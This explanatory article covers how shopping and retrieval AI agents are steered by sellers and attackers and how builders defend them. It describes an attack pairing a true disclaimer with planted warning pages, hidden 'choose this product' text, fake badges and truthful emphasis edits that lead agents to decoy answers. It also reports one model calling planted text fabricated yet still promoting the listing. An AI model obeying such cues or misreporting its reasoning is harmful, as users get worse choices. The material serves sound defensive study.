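Anyone approving an agent will encounter this dispute in vendors' test reports. If a vendor blocks 99% of prompt injections in a test made up only of commands, the result doesn't measure how badges or position affect the agent, so the approver should ask which manipulations the test contained.

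Incident counts have a similar problem. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP's team gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Based on incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, which OWASP attributes to security teams' efforts to stop it. The count could also depend on the definition and sources used, because few people would file a vulnerability report when an agent buys a mediocre product from the top row. A steered recommendation would also fit OWASP's entry on misinformation, which covers misleading output credible enough to influence a decision. That entry ranked near the top in the incident data.

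The narrow term is better for filters, as long as the builder separately measures how often any cue changes the agent's choice. This measurement can't replace a test of the filter, or vice versa.

Limiting the agent's powers doesn't remove the need for the second measurement. David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model and quotes the rule that a model reading a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. This limits the damage from a command to leak emails or empty an account. It does little about a salience cue, because the user authorized the agent to buy one of the listed staplers, and the agent has to read what the sellers wrote to choose one.

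### A true disclaimer backed by planted pages

*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) describes an attack that is hard to place under any of these definitions. A seller's listing states that the product does not contain a certain substance, which is true because the substance does not exist. An agent that doesn't recognize the name may look it up and find web pages, planted by the attacker, that link the substance to serious harm. To protect the user, the agent then favors the product with the disclaimer over rivals that never mention the substance.

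The researchers tested the idea on beauty products, food supplements, job postings and holiday rentals. Each model ranked seven real listings, one of which carried a disclaimer about an invented ingredient or contract term. The attack counted as successful if that listing finished in the top two, which would happen 29% of the time by chance. In the main condition, after the listings, the researchers supplied a search result containing the planted warning. For comparison, they put the warning in the user's message, ahead of the listings.

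The table pools results across models and shows how often the altered listing ranked in the top two when it was placed in the middle of the list. The margin of error is up to 7 percentage points in the first results column and up to about 3 in the others.

| Listings | Disclaimer alone | Warning in a search result | Warning in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
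| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The disclaimer alone had little or no effect compared with the unaltered listing. Rankings also stayed near their normal level for most models when the search returned no results, so the change in rankings came from the planted warning.

The models differed sharply, which the pooled figures don't show. When the warning appeared in a search result, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the altered listing higher than normal in most of the four categories. GPT-5.4, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly left it at its normal level or ranked it lower. The three models that ranked it higher were also among the most likely to search for the unfamiliar name.

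Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to deployed agents. The researchers wrote the search results, so they did not show that planted pages would reach an agent through a real search engine. They expect such pages to rank well because nobody else writes about an invented word. They also measured the agent's willingness to search separately, and for products they told it to take whatever steps it needed to be confident about the ingredients, which invites a search. On the other hand, they allowed only one search call, and an agent with more calls might look up the name later.

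Filters for instructions don't catch the disclaimer because neither the listing nor the web page contains an instruction. The disclaimer is short, visible and true, and an output filter wouldn't flag a ranked list of products. Removing the disclaimer is also risky because people with allergies rely on "free from" statements about real ingredients.

Training against injected instructions may still have helped. Davidson and colleagues suggest that some models resisted because their developers had taught them to trust search results less than the user's own words. The comparison in the table fits this explanation, since the same kind of warning was far more persuasive in the user's message. However, the warning also came earlier there, which may explain part of the difference. Most models were less affected in at least one category when the warning came after the listings but was still in the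 user's message.

The models could often recognize the planted text as fake when asked, but they seldom mentioned it while ranking. In a separate test, all but one called the text fake in at least 98% of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 80%. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the manipulation in 6% to 10% of its explanations after a search, depending on the category, and no other model exceeded 8%. In one case, Opus called the text fabricated but still promoted the listing.

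Telling an agent to distrust unfamiliar names would not solve the problem, because the agent would also reject many new ingredients and laws that exist. When the researchers asked the models to score how real each name seemed, long-established concepts outscored invented ones in at least 98% of pairs. Real concepts that first became public in 2026, after the models' training data ended, outscored invented ones in only 56% to 71% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

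This attack counts as prompt injection if the definition is based on untrusted content, but not if it requires an instruction. It leads the agent away from the user's goal whenever the agent chooses the product with the disclaimer over a better one. A reviewer who looks only at the listing will find nothing wrong, because the falsehood is on the web pages. To find it, the reviewer has to follow the agent's whole path from the listing to the search result.

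Marketplace rules leave the same gap. Davidson and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to review the listing policies of 15 platforms and spot-checked the results. All 15 require sellers to describe their own offers truthfully, eight restrict attempts to manipulate search or discovery, and three forbid unfair claims about competitors. None of the policies protects an AI agent that reads the listing. The planted pages might breach Google's spam policy, but marketplaces don't enforce it.

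The researchers propose a new clause that would forbid content engineered to steer or hijack an agent. They accept that platforms could enforce it only through spot checks. Read literally, the clause is very broad. It would cover a seller who puts battery life first because agents read the first line carefully. A workable rule would probably have to require falsity, concealment or an instruction as well.

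### Consumer law when the reader is an agent

Consumer law doesn't require a misleading practice to include an instruction either, but its main provisions on such practices protect people. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers practices likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. The overall presentation can deceive even when the information is correct, so moving a true sentence may still be unlawful. The directive also bans displaying a quality mark without authorization, which would cover some fake badges.

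It also bans shops from answering a consumer's online search without clearly disclosing paid ranking. If a shop labels a listing "Sponsored" but the agent shows the user its pick without the label, the shop has arguably complied, but the user never learns of the payment. The agent's builder can prevent this by repeating the label on the approval screen.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Hidden text that only a machine reads does not mislead a consumer directly, so the commission would have to argue that the seller misled the buyer through the agent. The commission can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.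 This test seems to fit hidden text better, because it does not require anyone to believe a false claim. But the loss on one stapler is trivial, so a case would depend on how many buyers the practice affected.

Competitors may be able to use the Lanham Act, a US federal statute that lets businesses sue over false or misleading claims in commercial advertising. A claim against the planted pages in the agent-ads attack is more promising than one against the true disclaimer, but a competitor would have to show that pages about an invented substance misrepresent somebody's goods.

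The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate the recipients of their service. The act defines a recipient as a person or a legal entity such as a company, so an agent does not qualify. A complaint about a pop-up that misleads only agents would therefore have to show that manipulating the agent also manipulates its user. The ban does not apply to practices that the consumer directive already covers.

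Legal claims are easiest to make when the cue would also have misled a person looking at the page, as a fake badge would. Hidden text is harder to fit under rules on deception, even though it is the easiest of the five cases to classify as prompt injection.

### Sorting cues by falsity, instruction, concealment and control

A builder can decide how to treat a cue without settling what counts as prompt injection. The builder only needs to record whether the cue makes a false claim, whether it contains instructions for the agent, what it hides from the user, and who controls it. The table lists these properties for the five cues and the agent-ads attack.

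| Cue | False? | Instruction? | What it conceals | Who controls it | Treat it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top rank bought by a seller | No | No | The payment, if the user never sees the label | Platform and seller | A salience cue; show the user the label |
| Honest badge | No | No | Nothing, if its criteria are public | Platform | Information, weighted by its criteria |
| Fake badge | Yes | No | That nobody awarded it | Seller | A false claim; check with the issuer |
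| "Choose this product" in hidden text | No claim to check | Yes | The text itself | Seller | Prompt injection; block and log it |
| True sentence moved to the top | No | No | Nothing | Seller or editor | A salience cue |
| Disclaimer backed by planted pages | Yes, on the pages | No | Who published the pages | Attacker, in both places | Planted false information; check the sources |

Instructions are the simplest to deal with, because the agent never needs to obey a listing, even when the instruction is visible. In Saha and colleagues' trials, some skill descriptions openly told the agent to choose them. These were prompt injections in the narrow sense, since a skill's author has no authority over the user's agent. "Order today" is harmless by comparison, but the agent loses nothing by ignoring it, so the builder doesn't need a perfect test for which imperatives are malicious.

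A text's authority depends on who wrote it, not where it appears in the conversation. When a user clicks one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, they send a request that a company wrote. An agent that trusts everything in the user's message would obey it.

Detecting a false claim requires checking it against a source outside the page. If that isn't possible, the builder can leave the claim out or tell the user it is unverified. Hidden text is a reason to investigate further but does not prove an attack, because web pages also hide text for ordinary purposes, such as menus and descriptions for screen readers.

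Someone can buy an option's rank or move a sentence without using falsehoods, instructions or hidden text, so a security filter has no grounds to block these cues. The agent's builder should instead ask whether the party that controls the cue gains from the agent's choice, and whether the cue adds any information beyond the options' known attributes. If the party gains and the cue adds no information, the builder should hide the cue from the agent.

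## Rebuilding the options as uniform records before the choice

Hiding cues one at a time works only for the cues the builder has thought of. The alternative is *canonicalization*, which copies the relevant facts from each listing into records of identical form and has the agent choose from those records alone. Presentation cues such as colored cards and superlatives can't sway the agent because it never receives them.

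Agents often choose well when presentation doesn't interfere. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces, each in two versions with the same products, prices and facts. One version was neutral, and the other used sponsored slots, fees revealed late, badges and similar devices to favor products other than the best match for the request. Agents from five model families bought the best match in 78.6% of runs in the neutral shops but only 17.3% in the others. Canonicalization aims to give the agent something like the neutral shop, whatever the real one looks like.

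### An example with four power banks

This example is an illustration with invented listings and choices, not an experiment. A user asks for a power bank (a portable battery for charging phones) that holds at least 20,000 mAh, weighs at most 450 g and arrives by Friday. The user wants the cheapest one, with shipping included. The shop shows four:

| Place | Badge | Page text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sponsored | Voltcrest Summit Pro. The ultimate power bank for serious hikers! 20,000 mAh, a feather-light 15.5 oz. $39.99, free shipping. Arrives Thursday. |
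| 2 | Overall Pick | Brightpeak 20K. Trusted by 50,000 adventurers. A massive 20 Ah in just 1.1 lb. $29.99, free shipping. Arrives Wednesday. |
| 3 | Only 3 left | Kestrin Air. Our lightest ever, at 380 g! 20,000 mAh. $27.00. Arrives Friday. |
| 4 | None | Tarnfell PB-20. Capacity 20000 mAh, weight 410 g. $31.50 plus $4.00 shipping. Arrives Thursday. |

Suppose the agent reads this page and buys the Brightpeak, which has the shop's endorsement and a low price. The page lists its weight as 1.1 lb, which is 499 g and over the user's limit of 450 g, but the difference in units makes this easy to miss.

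### Fixing the fields before reading any listing

The builder's program first turns the request into a specification. In this example, the specification sets limits on capacity, weight and delivery date, and makes total price the quantity to minimize. The program writes the specification before any listing reaches the agent, and nothing in a listing can change it afterward, so a seller who advertises a built-in flashlight can't make flashlights a criterion.

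Without a fixed specification, agents tend to add their own priorities. In the CAVEAT experiments, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol requests with two equally important preferences and varied only which one came first. Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that best met the first-mentioned preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other.

A specification doesn't help with options the agent never finds. The largest CAVEAT shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages, and with steering switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first page in every run and never bought the best product. A fixed specification alone raised its success rate from 0% to 6.7%. A tool for checking the search and any missing facts before buying raised it to 66.7%, and the two together raised it to 80.0%. Each figure comes from about 15 runs, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.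 Canonicalization has the same limit as the specification, because it makes the listed options uniform but doesn't change who chose which options to list.

The specification can also omit something that matters. Someone who plans to fly with a power bank needs to know its energy in watt-hours, which airlines restrict, but may not think to ask. A standard list of fields for each kind of product reduces this risk. *AutoPKG* (2026) describes a system that generates such lists with a language model and sorts the fields by importance to buyers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also suggests asking a model to propose categories for an agent that recommends products from their reviews. The model should work from the kind of product, not from the listings on the page, because sellers could use the listings to influence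 the fields.

### Extracting the values in isolation

Some model has to read the sellers' text, and the text may sway it. Security researchers address this by splitting the agent into two models. In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) summarizes, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data directly, while a quarantined model reads that data but can only return values. CaMeL refines this pattern by having the privileged model write a program that then runs on the untrusted data, and by tagging each value as coming from a trusted or an untrusted source.

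In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design for screening résumés, an isolated model reads each résumé separately and fills in fixed fields such as years of experience, and a later step compares the fields. The same design suits product listings. For each listing, a model without tools receives only that listing and the list of fields, with no information about rival products. An ordinary program rejects any answer in the wrong format, such as a weight that isn't a number with a unit. If a hotel description says "always book this hotel" (one of their examples), the record has no field for that instruction.

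Isolation also protects rivals from disparagement. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a listing for an engine hose that rose from tenth place to first after an attack added a made-up review praising the hose and disparaging named competitors. A reader that extracts only the hose's own size and price would discard the review.

Isolation can't make the values true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which text in an email leads the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends. The attacker never triggers a tool call, but their content still gets through inside a value. When an agent is choosing what to buy, one wrong number can change its choice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the same limit for résumés, since a candidate can trick the model reading the résumé into reporting extra years of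 experience.

The reader may also invent values without any attack. *Can Complementary Signals Bridge Similarity Islands?* (2026), a paper on product recommendation, guards against this with an extraction prompt that tells the model to leave a field empty unless it has a verbatim snippet of at most 12 words from the listing to support the value. If the reader returns its snippets, a program can catch its inventions by checking that each snippet occurs in the listing, but this check can't detect false claims by the seller.

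Errors last longer when a company extracts values once and stores them. *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026) warns that specifications a model invents while cleaning up a messy product record become a permanent part of the search index. The builder should therefore keep the original text and extract the values again when a listing changes.

### Taking the values from a product feed

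A *product feed* is a data file in which a merchant describes its products in agreed fields, so it can spare the builder much of the extraction. Merchants that join the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for buying through AI agents, start by uploading a feed to OpenAI that gives ChatGPT their product titles, descriptions, images, prices and stock. So far only approved partners can do this. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* specifies that an empty value does not mean zero or "false". This rule can keep an agent from reading a missing shipping cost as free shipping.

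Structured data alone does not canonicalize the options, however. The feed still contains seller-written titles and descriptions, and its schema includes fields for real brand and seller names. According to Search Engine Land, merchants can also put a popularity score, return rate, review count and average rating in the ChatGPT feed, whereas Google keeps reviews outside its feed. Merchants may therefore be reporting the ratings they benefit from.

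If the records arrive in ranked order with a field for badges, the agent still receives the same cues. In ACES, the "Overall Pick" badge had a larger effect in the JSON list than on the page. A feed therefore only supplies values for the records, and the builder still has to carry out the other steps.

### Checking the values

Prices need checking even when every number on the page is true. In one CAVEAT test, the search results showed the price of a product's basic version, and the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. With no other steering, GPT-5.6 Terra made a poor purchase in 35 of 60 runs, buying that product each time. The builder should fill the price field from the total at checkout. In the power bank example, the checkout adds $11.95 for shipping to the Kestrin's $27.00, for a total of $38.95.

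The record builder can check a weight or capacity against the manufacturer's data sheet, although the manufacturer may also be the seller. Ratings are harder to check because of fake reviews. If the builder has no independent source for a rating, it can record who supplied the rating and how many reviews it is based on, or omit ratings for every option.

If a record is missing a value, a source's reputation can influence the choice again. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a store the model tended to favor and one from a store it tended to avoid. When a listing lacked a price, some agents chose the favored store and explained that it was usually cheap. Listing the same price for both products reduced the favored store's share with all five models tested, by 2.8 to 28.3 percentage points.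 A builder who finds a gap should look up the value or tell the user it is missing, so the model doesn't have to guess.

### Unifying units, length and style

Ordinary code should do the conversion because it gets the arithmetic right every time. *Lines and Ladders* (2026) describes a retail system that converts 12 lb to 192 oz, merges values that mean the same thing and standardizes brand names. The system groups products for pricing, so it can treat "Soy" and "Soy Blend" as one value, but a shopper allergic to something in the blend needs them kept separate.

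The same system ignores differences of up to 5% when it matches converted numbers. This tolerance is sensible for grouping, but if a builder also applied it to the user's limits, a 470 g power bank would pass a 450 g limit.

All records should have the same fields in the same order. If a fact, such as how a keyboard feels, needs a sentence, the same component should write that sentence for every option, at the same length. Otherwise the seller with the longest description gets the fullest record.

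### Dropping a badge or stating what it means

A badge belongs in the records only if it adds information that the user cares about and the other fields don't cover. "Sponsored" shows who paid for placement, so it belongs on the approval screen instead of in the records. "Only 3 left" can also be left out of the records, unless the user needs more than three.

If the shop won't explain how it awards the "Overall Pick" badge, the builder can't judge what it adds and should drop it. If the shop gives the badge to products with few returns, every option's record should contain the return rate itself and name the shop as the source. Suppose buyers return 4% of the badged power banks and 10% of the others, and a return costs the user $20 in time and postage. The badge is then worth 0.06 × $20 = $1.20. An agent that knows both rates can work out that this doesn't justify paying $5 more, but the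 models in ACES had only the label to go by.

Some endorsements are not based on a number. A battery's safety certificate, for example, may be the most important information on the page, and dropping it would leave the user worse off. The builder can keep it as a typed field that records the issuer, the standard and whether the issuer confirmed the certificate. The field needs separate values for "no" and "unknown", since a missing badge may only mean that the shop awards one per page. The agent may still give the certificate too much weight, and it is an open question whether stating the criterion prevents this.

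Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* that platforms tag preselected defaults and popularity badges in machine-readable form, so that agents can recognize and discount them. They tested six models in a simulated grocery shop. With extended reasoning off, the chance that a model chose a product rose from about 50% to 92% when the product was preselected, and to 96% with a message that other shoppers preferred it.

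They did not test this proposal. Tags would probably help a program that deletes badges more than a model that has to discount them, because the badges in the ACES list were already in labeled fields. Platforms that profit from badges also have little reason to tag them accurately.

### Replacing names with neutral identifiers

Canonicalization can give brand names more influence if it leaves them in, because uniform records produce more ties for a name to break. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three models sets of ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and ingredients. In each set, one product had a well-known brand name and the other nine had invented ones. The models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand had even the smallest advantage tested, such as a slightly higher rating, they recommended it 64%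 to 80% of the time, so the well-known name acted mostly as a tiebreaker.

The builder therefore replaces each name with an arbitrary code, such as K7, and ordinary software keeps the key that links codes to products. Random codes are safer than 1, 2 and 3, which can look like a ranking.

The records must also leave out web addresses. Song and colleagues masked the names and addresses of sources in searches for products, hotels and papers, which weakened the models' preferences between sources. Most of the effect came from masking the addresses. In another test, they swapped the displayed sources of two products without changing the titles or descriptions. Each model chose the same product more often when it appeared to come from a favored store, by 19 to 65 percentage points.

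Names also carry information that the user may need. One user may own accessories that fit only one brand, and another may want to avoid a company that has just recalled a battery. The builder can add fields for compatibility, warranty and recalls, but any information without a field is lost. A model may also recognize a famous product from its specifications, in which case replacing the name with a code hides little. The approval screen should always show the real name.

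### The records and the choice

In the power bank example, the agent now receives four records in random order. The table adds the product names, which the agent doesn't see.

| Code | Capacity | Weight | Arrives | Total price | Within the limits? | Product (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 20,000 mAh | 380 g | Friday | $38.95 | Yes | Kestrin |
| T9 | 20,000 mAh | 410 g | Thursday | $35.50 | Yes | Tarnfell |
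| K7 | 20,000 mAh | 499 g | Wednesday | $29.99 | No, too heavy | Brightpeak |
| Q4 | 20,000 mAh | 439 g | Thursday | $39.99 | Yes | Voltcrest |

The agent chooses T9, the cheapest of the three that meet every limit. On the page, this was the plain listing in last place.

When a request is this precise, a short program can filter and sort the records, so no language model has to choose. If the user had asked for "something light that isn't too expensive", a model would have to weigh 380 g at $38.95 against 410 g at $35.50, and the order of the records could still affect its answer.

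One false value would defeat the procedure, and nothing in the record would look wrong. If the Brightpeak's seller had given its weight as 0.95 lb, the record would show 431 g, and the Brightpeak would meet every limit and be chosen at $29.99.

### Tests of parts of the procedure

Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure on an agent that chooses among options. Wang's trials with tools covered two of the steps, using labeled fields and removing sales text. Together, these steps led both models to choose the right tool more often.

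The closest test with whole listings is in *SCI-Defense*, where Yu and colleagues processed every listing the same way before GPT-4o mini ranked them. In one version, a model paraphrased each description in neutral language. In another, a program cut each description to 500 characters. The researchers compared both with their own detector, which moves suspicious listings to the bottom. Most searches had ten listings, one of which contained text added to raise its rank.

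| Treatment | Attacked listings in the top three | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings pushed out of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | – | – |
| Neutral paraphrase | 7.9% | 98 of 105 | 4.0% |
| Cut to 500 characters | 5.0% | 104 of 105 | 4.5% |
| Detector | 0.4% | 104 of 105 | 0.6% |

Cutting the descriptions worked well partly because the attack text came at the end of long ones. It would probably not remove a sales pitch that a seller put first. Paraphrasing took ten extra model calls per ranking, and extracting each listing separately would take about as many.

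Whether the loss of the displaced honest listings matters depends on why they ranked well. In a separate test, 44 listings were in the top three after harmless style edits, and paraphrasing pushed 30 of them back out. Yu and colleagues count this as harm to honest sellers, but it may benefit the user, because the edits changed the wording and not the product. Neither treatment goes as far as building records, since a paraphrased listing can still contain its brand name and any false claims.

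Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested a defense they call input canonicalization, but on agents that set prices in a simulated market. They measured profits on an index where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is firms jointly maximizing profits. With GPT-4o, adding one sentence about weak demand lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88, and deleting that sentence raised it to 0.08. Results were mixed for attacks that changed how numbers appeared.

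The deleted sentence added no useful information in that market, because the agent already had the true demand figures. Lee and Park point out that such commentary may be informative elsewhere, and a program that deletes it will do so whether or not it is useful.

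## Neutralizing emphasis in documents that contain only true statements

Power banks can be described in uniform records because they all have a weight and a price. An encyclopedia article has no such fixed fields, so an agent that answers questions from documents has to read the text itself, including any emphasis its editors added. Zhou and colleagues, whose definition of prompt injection excludes misleading emphasis, tested how far emphasis can mislead such an agent and how much of that emphasis a simple program can remove beforehand.

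### How the agent takes a wrong turn

The agents in the study use *retrieval-augmented generation*, meaning they search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. Some questions take several searches. Suppose a user asks which drug reverses the effect of the active ingredient in Pradaxa, a blood thinner. The agent must first find that the ingredient is dabigatran, and then that idarucizumab reverses dabigatran. At each step, its options are the names in the document it has just read, and its choice determines what it reads next. An attacker only has to make the agent choose one wrong name, which the researchers call a decoy.

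In one illustration, someone edits the Pradaxa evidence without adding a false statement. The editor adds a sentence truthfully linking Pradaxa to warfarin, another blood thinner, moves a sentence about warfarin and vitamin K to the top in bold, and moves the sentence about idarucizumab into a block of additional facts further down. The agent relies on the warfarin sentence and answers "vitamin K", which counteracts warfarin but not Pradaxa.

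The attack uses four types of salience cue:

| Cue | What the editor changes |
|---|---|
| Position | Moves the decoy's sentence up, or the correct option's sentence down |
| Tone | Adds words of certainty near the decoy, or words of doubt near the correct option |
| Formatting | Gives the decoy bold type, a heading, or a place in a list or table |
| Nearby context | Adds a true sentence that mentions the decoy in a role like the one the question is about |

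The researchers did not allow false claims or instructions, and the added sentence could not state that the decoy was the answer. They capped the edits at 30% of a document's length, but the average attack used only 8.4%. Any Wikipedia editor could make such changes.

### When emphasis outweighs relevance

Zhou and colleagues describe the agent's choice with a simple score for each option:

score = αR + βS.

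R is the option's relevance to the question and S is its salience in the text, both between 0 and 1. The weights α and β express how much each of them counts for a particular model. Let ΔR be the correct option's lead in relevance and ΔS the decoy's lead in salience. The agent chooses the decoy when

α·ΔR < β·ΔS.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. In the original document, the correct option has relevance R = 0.9 and salience S = 0.6, and the decoy has R = 0.7 and S = 0.3. Their scores are 1.20 and 0.85, so the agent chooses correctly. An editor then lowers the correct option's salience to 0.2 and raises the decoy's to 0.8. The scores become 1.00 and 1.10, and the agent chooses the decoy. The edits work because β·ΔS is 0.3 and α·ΔR is only 0.2. They would have failed if the decoy's relevance had been 0.4, because α·ΔR would then have been 0.5.

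The researchers don't claim that language models calculate such a sum, and nobody has measured α or β for a real model. But the formula predicts that attacks should work best when the decoy's role closely resembles the correct option's. To test this, they divided their 144 test questions into three groups of 48 by how close this resemblance was. The attack succeeded on 95.8% of the questions with the closest decoys, 85.4% of the middle group and 68.8% of those with the most distant decoys.

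The formula also assumes that the edits leave R unchanged. This is reasonable for bold type, but a new sentence gives the agent more information about the decoy and could change how relevant it seems.

When a question takes several steps, the attacker has several chances to mislead the agent. If each of three steps goes wrong 30% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can influence all three. If only one step is vulnerable, the risk stays at 30%. Later searches seldom repair an early mistake, because by then the agent is reading documents about the wrong thing.

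### The test on 144 questions

No existing set of questions recorded which decoys a document contained, so Zhou and colleagues built one from Wikipedia articles about companies and drugs. Each of its 524 questions takes three steps to answer. They kept a question only if at least two of three models reached the right answer by the intended route. They set aside 144 questions for the test, half on finance and half on medicine, each with at least two plausible decoys. The results therefore describe questions that are open to this attack, and the rate for ordinary questions would be lower.

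The *attack success rate* is the share of eligible trials in which a manipulation causes the intended wrong choice. A trial was eligible if the agent had answered correctly from the unedited documents, which GPT-5.1 did for all 144 questions. The main test counted any wrong name the agent searched for after seeing an edited document.

The attack succeeded on 120 of the 144 questions, or 83.3%. It led the agent to the decoy the researchers had picked in 52.1% of cases and changed the final answer in 63.2%. Someone who has to approve an agent will usually care most about how often the final answer changed. All three rates are for an attacker who could revise the edits up to six times per question after seeing what the agent searched for.

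In this test, the agent always received the article it searched for. With a real search system that returned three documents at a time, the success rate was 75.0%. Of the edited documents, 97.1% stayed among the top three results.

The researchers then tested the same edited documents, without adapting them, on other models and on agents of other designs. The table shows the attack success rate for an agent that searches and reads in a plain loop, one that also reviews its own work, and one that must write its searches in a fixed data format.

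| Model | Plain loop | Loop with self-review | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.3% | 61.7% | 59.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 51.8% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2% | 49.6% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.0% | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.5% | 58.7% | 68.3% |

With GPT-5.1, the edits' success rate fell by more than 20 points when only the agent's design changed, so part of the 83.3% probably came from tailoring the edits to one design. The rest of the effect persisted when the design changed, and neither alternative design consistently protected the other four models. All five models date from 2025.

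### Why filters for instructions and false claims miss it

Zhou and colleagues also tried six existing defenses and one of their own on GPT-5.1. The last column shows how often the agent still answered correctly when the documents were clean.

| Defense | Attack success | Correct on clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 100% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 82.6% | 100% |
| Tags that mark retrieved text as data | 81.2% | 100% |
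| Fact check of each document | 83.0% | 100% |
| Self-consistency (majority of three runs) | 75.7% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrase | 50.7% | 88.9% |
| Summarization | 39.6% | 77.8% |
| Normalization | 15.3% | 94.4% |
| Normalization, adaptive attacker | 23.6% | 94.4% |

The instruction filter failed partly because the researchers, under the rules of the attack, had already discarded every edit that a different instruction detector flagged, which left little for the filter to find.

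The fact check failed for a similar reason. A language model examined each document separately and removed those with serious problems. The documents were mostly accurate, so it removed almost none of them. It never examined the agent's inference from them, which is where the error occurred.

Self-consistency runs the agent several times with some randomness and keeps the majority result. This helps when errors are random, but here every run reads the same edited document and tends to make the same mistake. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), by an independent team, reports the same weakness in a different setting. The team arranged truthful posts to suggest one of 1,090 rumors without stating it. In one feed about a siege, some posts mentioned visible hostages and another gave a count of 13 people, and the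 agent concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumors. A majority vote of five agents still accepted 59.6% to 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Another model that reviewed the posts and the agents' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%.

Paraphrasing and summarizing helped more because they broke up the emphasis, but they also lost facts that the agent needed. Their attack success rates may make them look weaker than they are, because any wrong search counted as a success for the attacker. Summarization made the agent fail on 22.2% of questions with unattacked documents, so the summaries themselves probably caused part of its 39.6% attack success rate. The same applies to normalization on a smaller scale, since it caused failures on 5.6% of questions with unattacked documents.

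Those clean-document results also indicate that the attack succeeds mostly because of which edits it makes, rather than because any heavy editing confuses the agent. Normalization reorders and strips every document, but its edits aren't chosen to mislead, and GPT-5.1 still answered 94.4% of the questions correctly.

### The five normalization steps

The researchers' own defense, Salience Normalization, is a program that processes each document in five steps before the agent reads it. It needs no language model and takes less than 50 milliseconds per document. The researchers left out one step at a time to see what each contributes. With all five steps, the attack succeeded 15.3% of the time.

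| Step | Cue it targets | Attack success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the text into separate sentences | Nearby context | 22.2% |
| 2. Shuffle the sentences | Position | 27.8% |
| 3. Remove headings, bold type, lists and tables of facts, keeping their content as plain text | Formatting | 24.3% |
| 4. Delete words of certainty and doubt, from a list of 40 | Tone | 18.1% |
| 5. Weaken wording that assigns a role to a name, using 22 patterns | Nearby context | 36.1% |

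The fifth step has the largest effect, as leaving it out raises the attack's success rate by 20.8 percentage points. For example, this step changes "is the primary subsidiary of" to "is a subsidiary of". When a sentence contains unusually many phrases of this kind, the program also deletes superlatives and adds a note that the name is one among several. Shuffling has the second-largest effect, at 12.5 points. Deleting words of certainty and doubt contributes only 2.8 points, or four questions out of 144.

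The five increases add up to 52 points, but the whole defense removes 68, so when one step is missing, the others partly compensate.

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defense and designs the manipulation to evade it. In this test, the attacker had the word lists and the shuffling method, and could run the program on each edit before trying it on the agent. The attack success rate rose from 15.3% to 23.6%, mainly because the attacker used phrasing that the lists didn't cover. Zhou and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to extend the lists to a new field, and the lists will need updating as attackers find other phrases.

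The program derives the shuffled order from the document and the query, so an attacker who knows both can predict it. A builder could easily prevent this by adding a secret value to the calculation, although the study suggests that wording matters more to an adaptive attacker than order.

Normalization also does not change the order of the documents. Whether that order matters depends on what else the agent has retrieved. In a test of questions about images, *Lost at the End* (2026) reports that a model's errors followed whichever passage came first in the prompt, regardless of its search ranking. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found only small effects of position on average accuracy with realistic search results, because helpful and misleading passages both tend to rank near the top. That balance offers little reassurance against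 an attacker, who chooses which passage to promote.

### The added sentence is more than formatting

Adding a true sentence contributed most to the attack. Without it, the attack's success rate fell by 25.0 points, compared with 15.2 without formatting changes and 12.5 without moving the decoy up. Added sentences also made up 31.7% of the edits in successful attacks. An added sentence is new content even if it is true, so "emphasis" is a misleading name for it.

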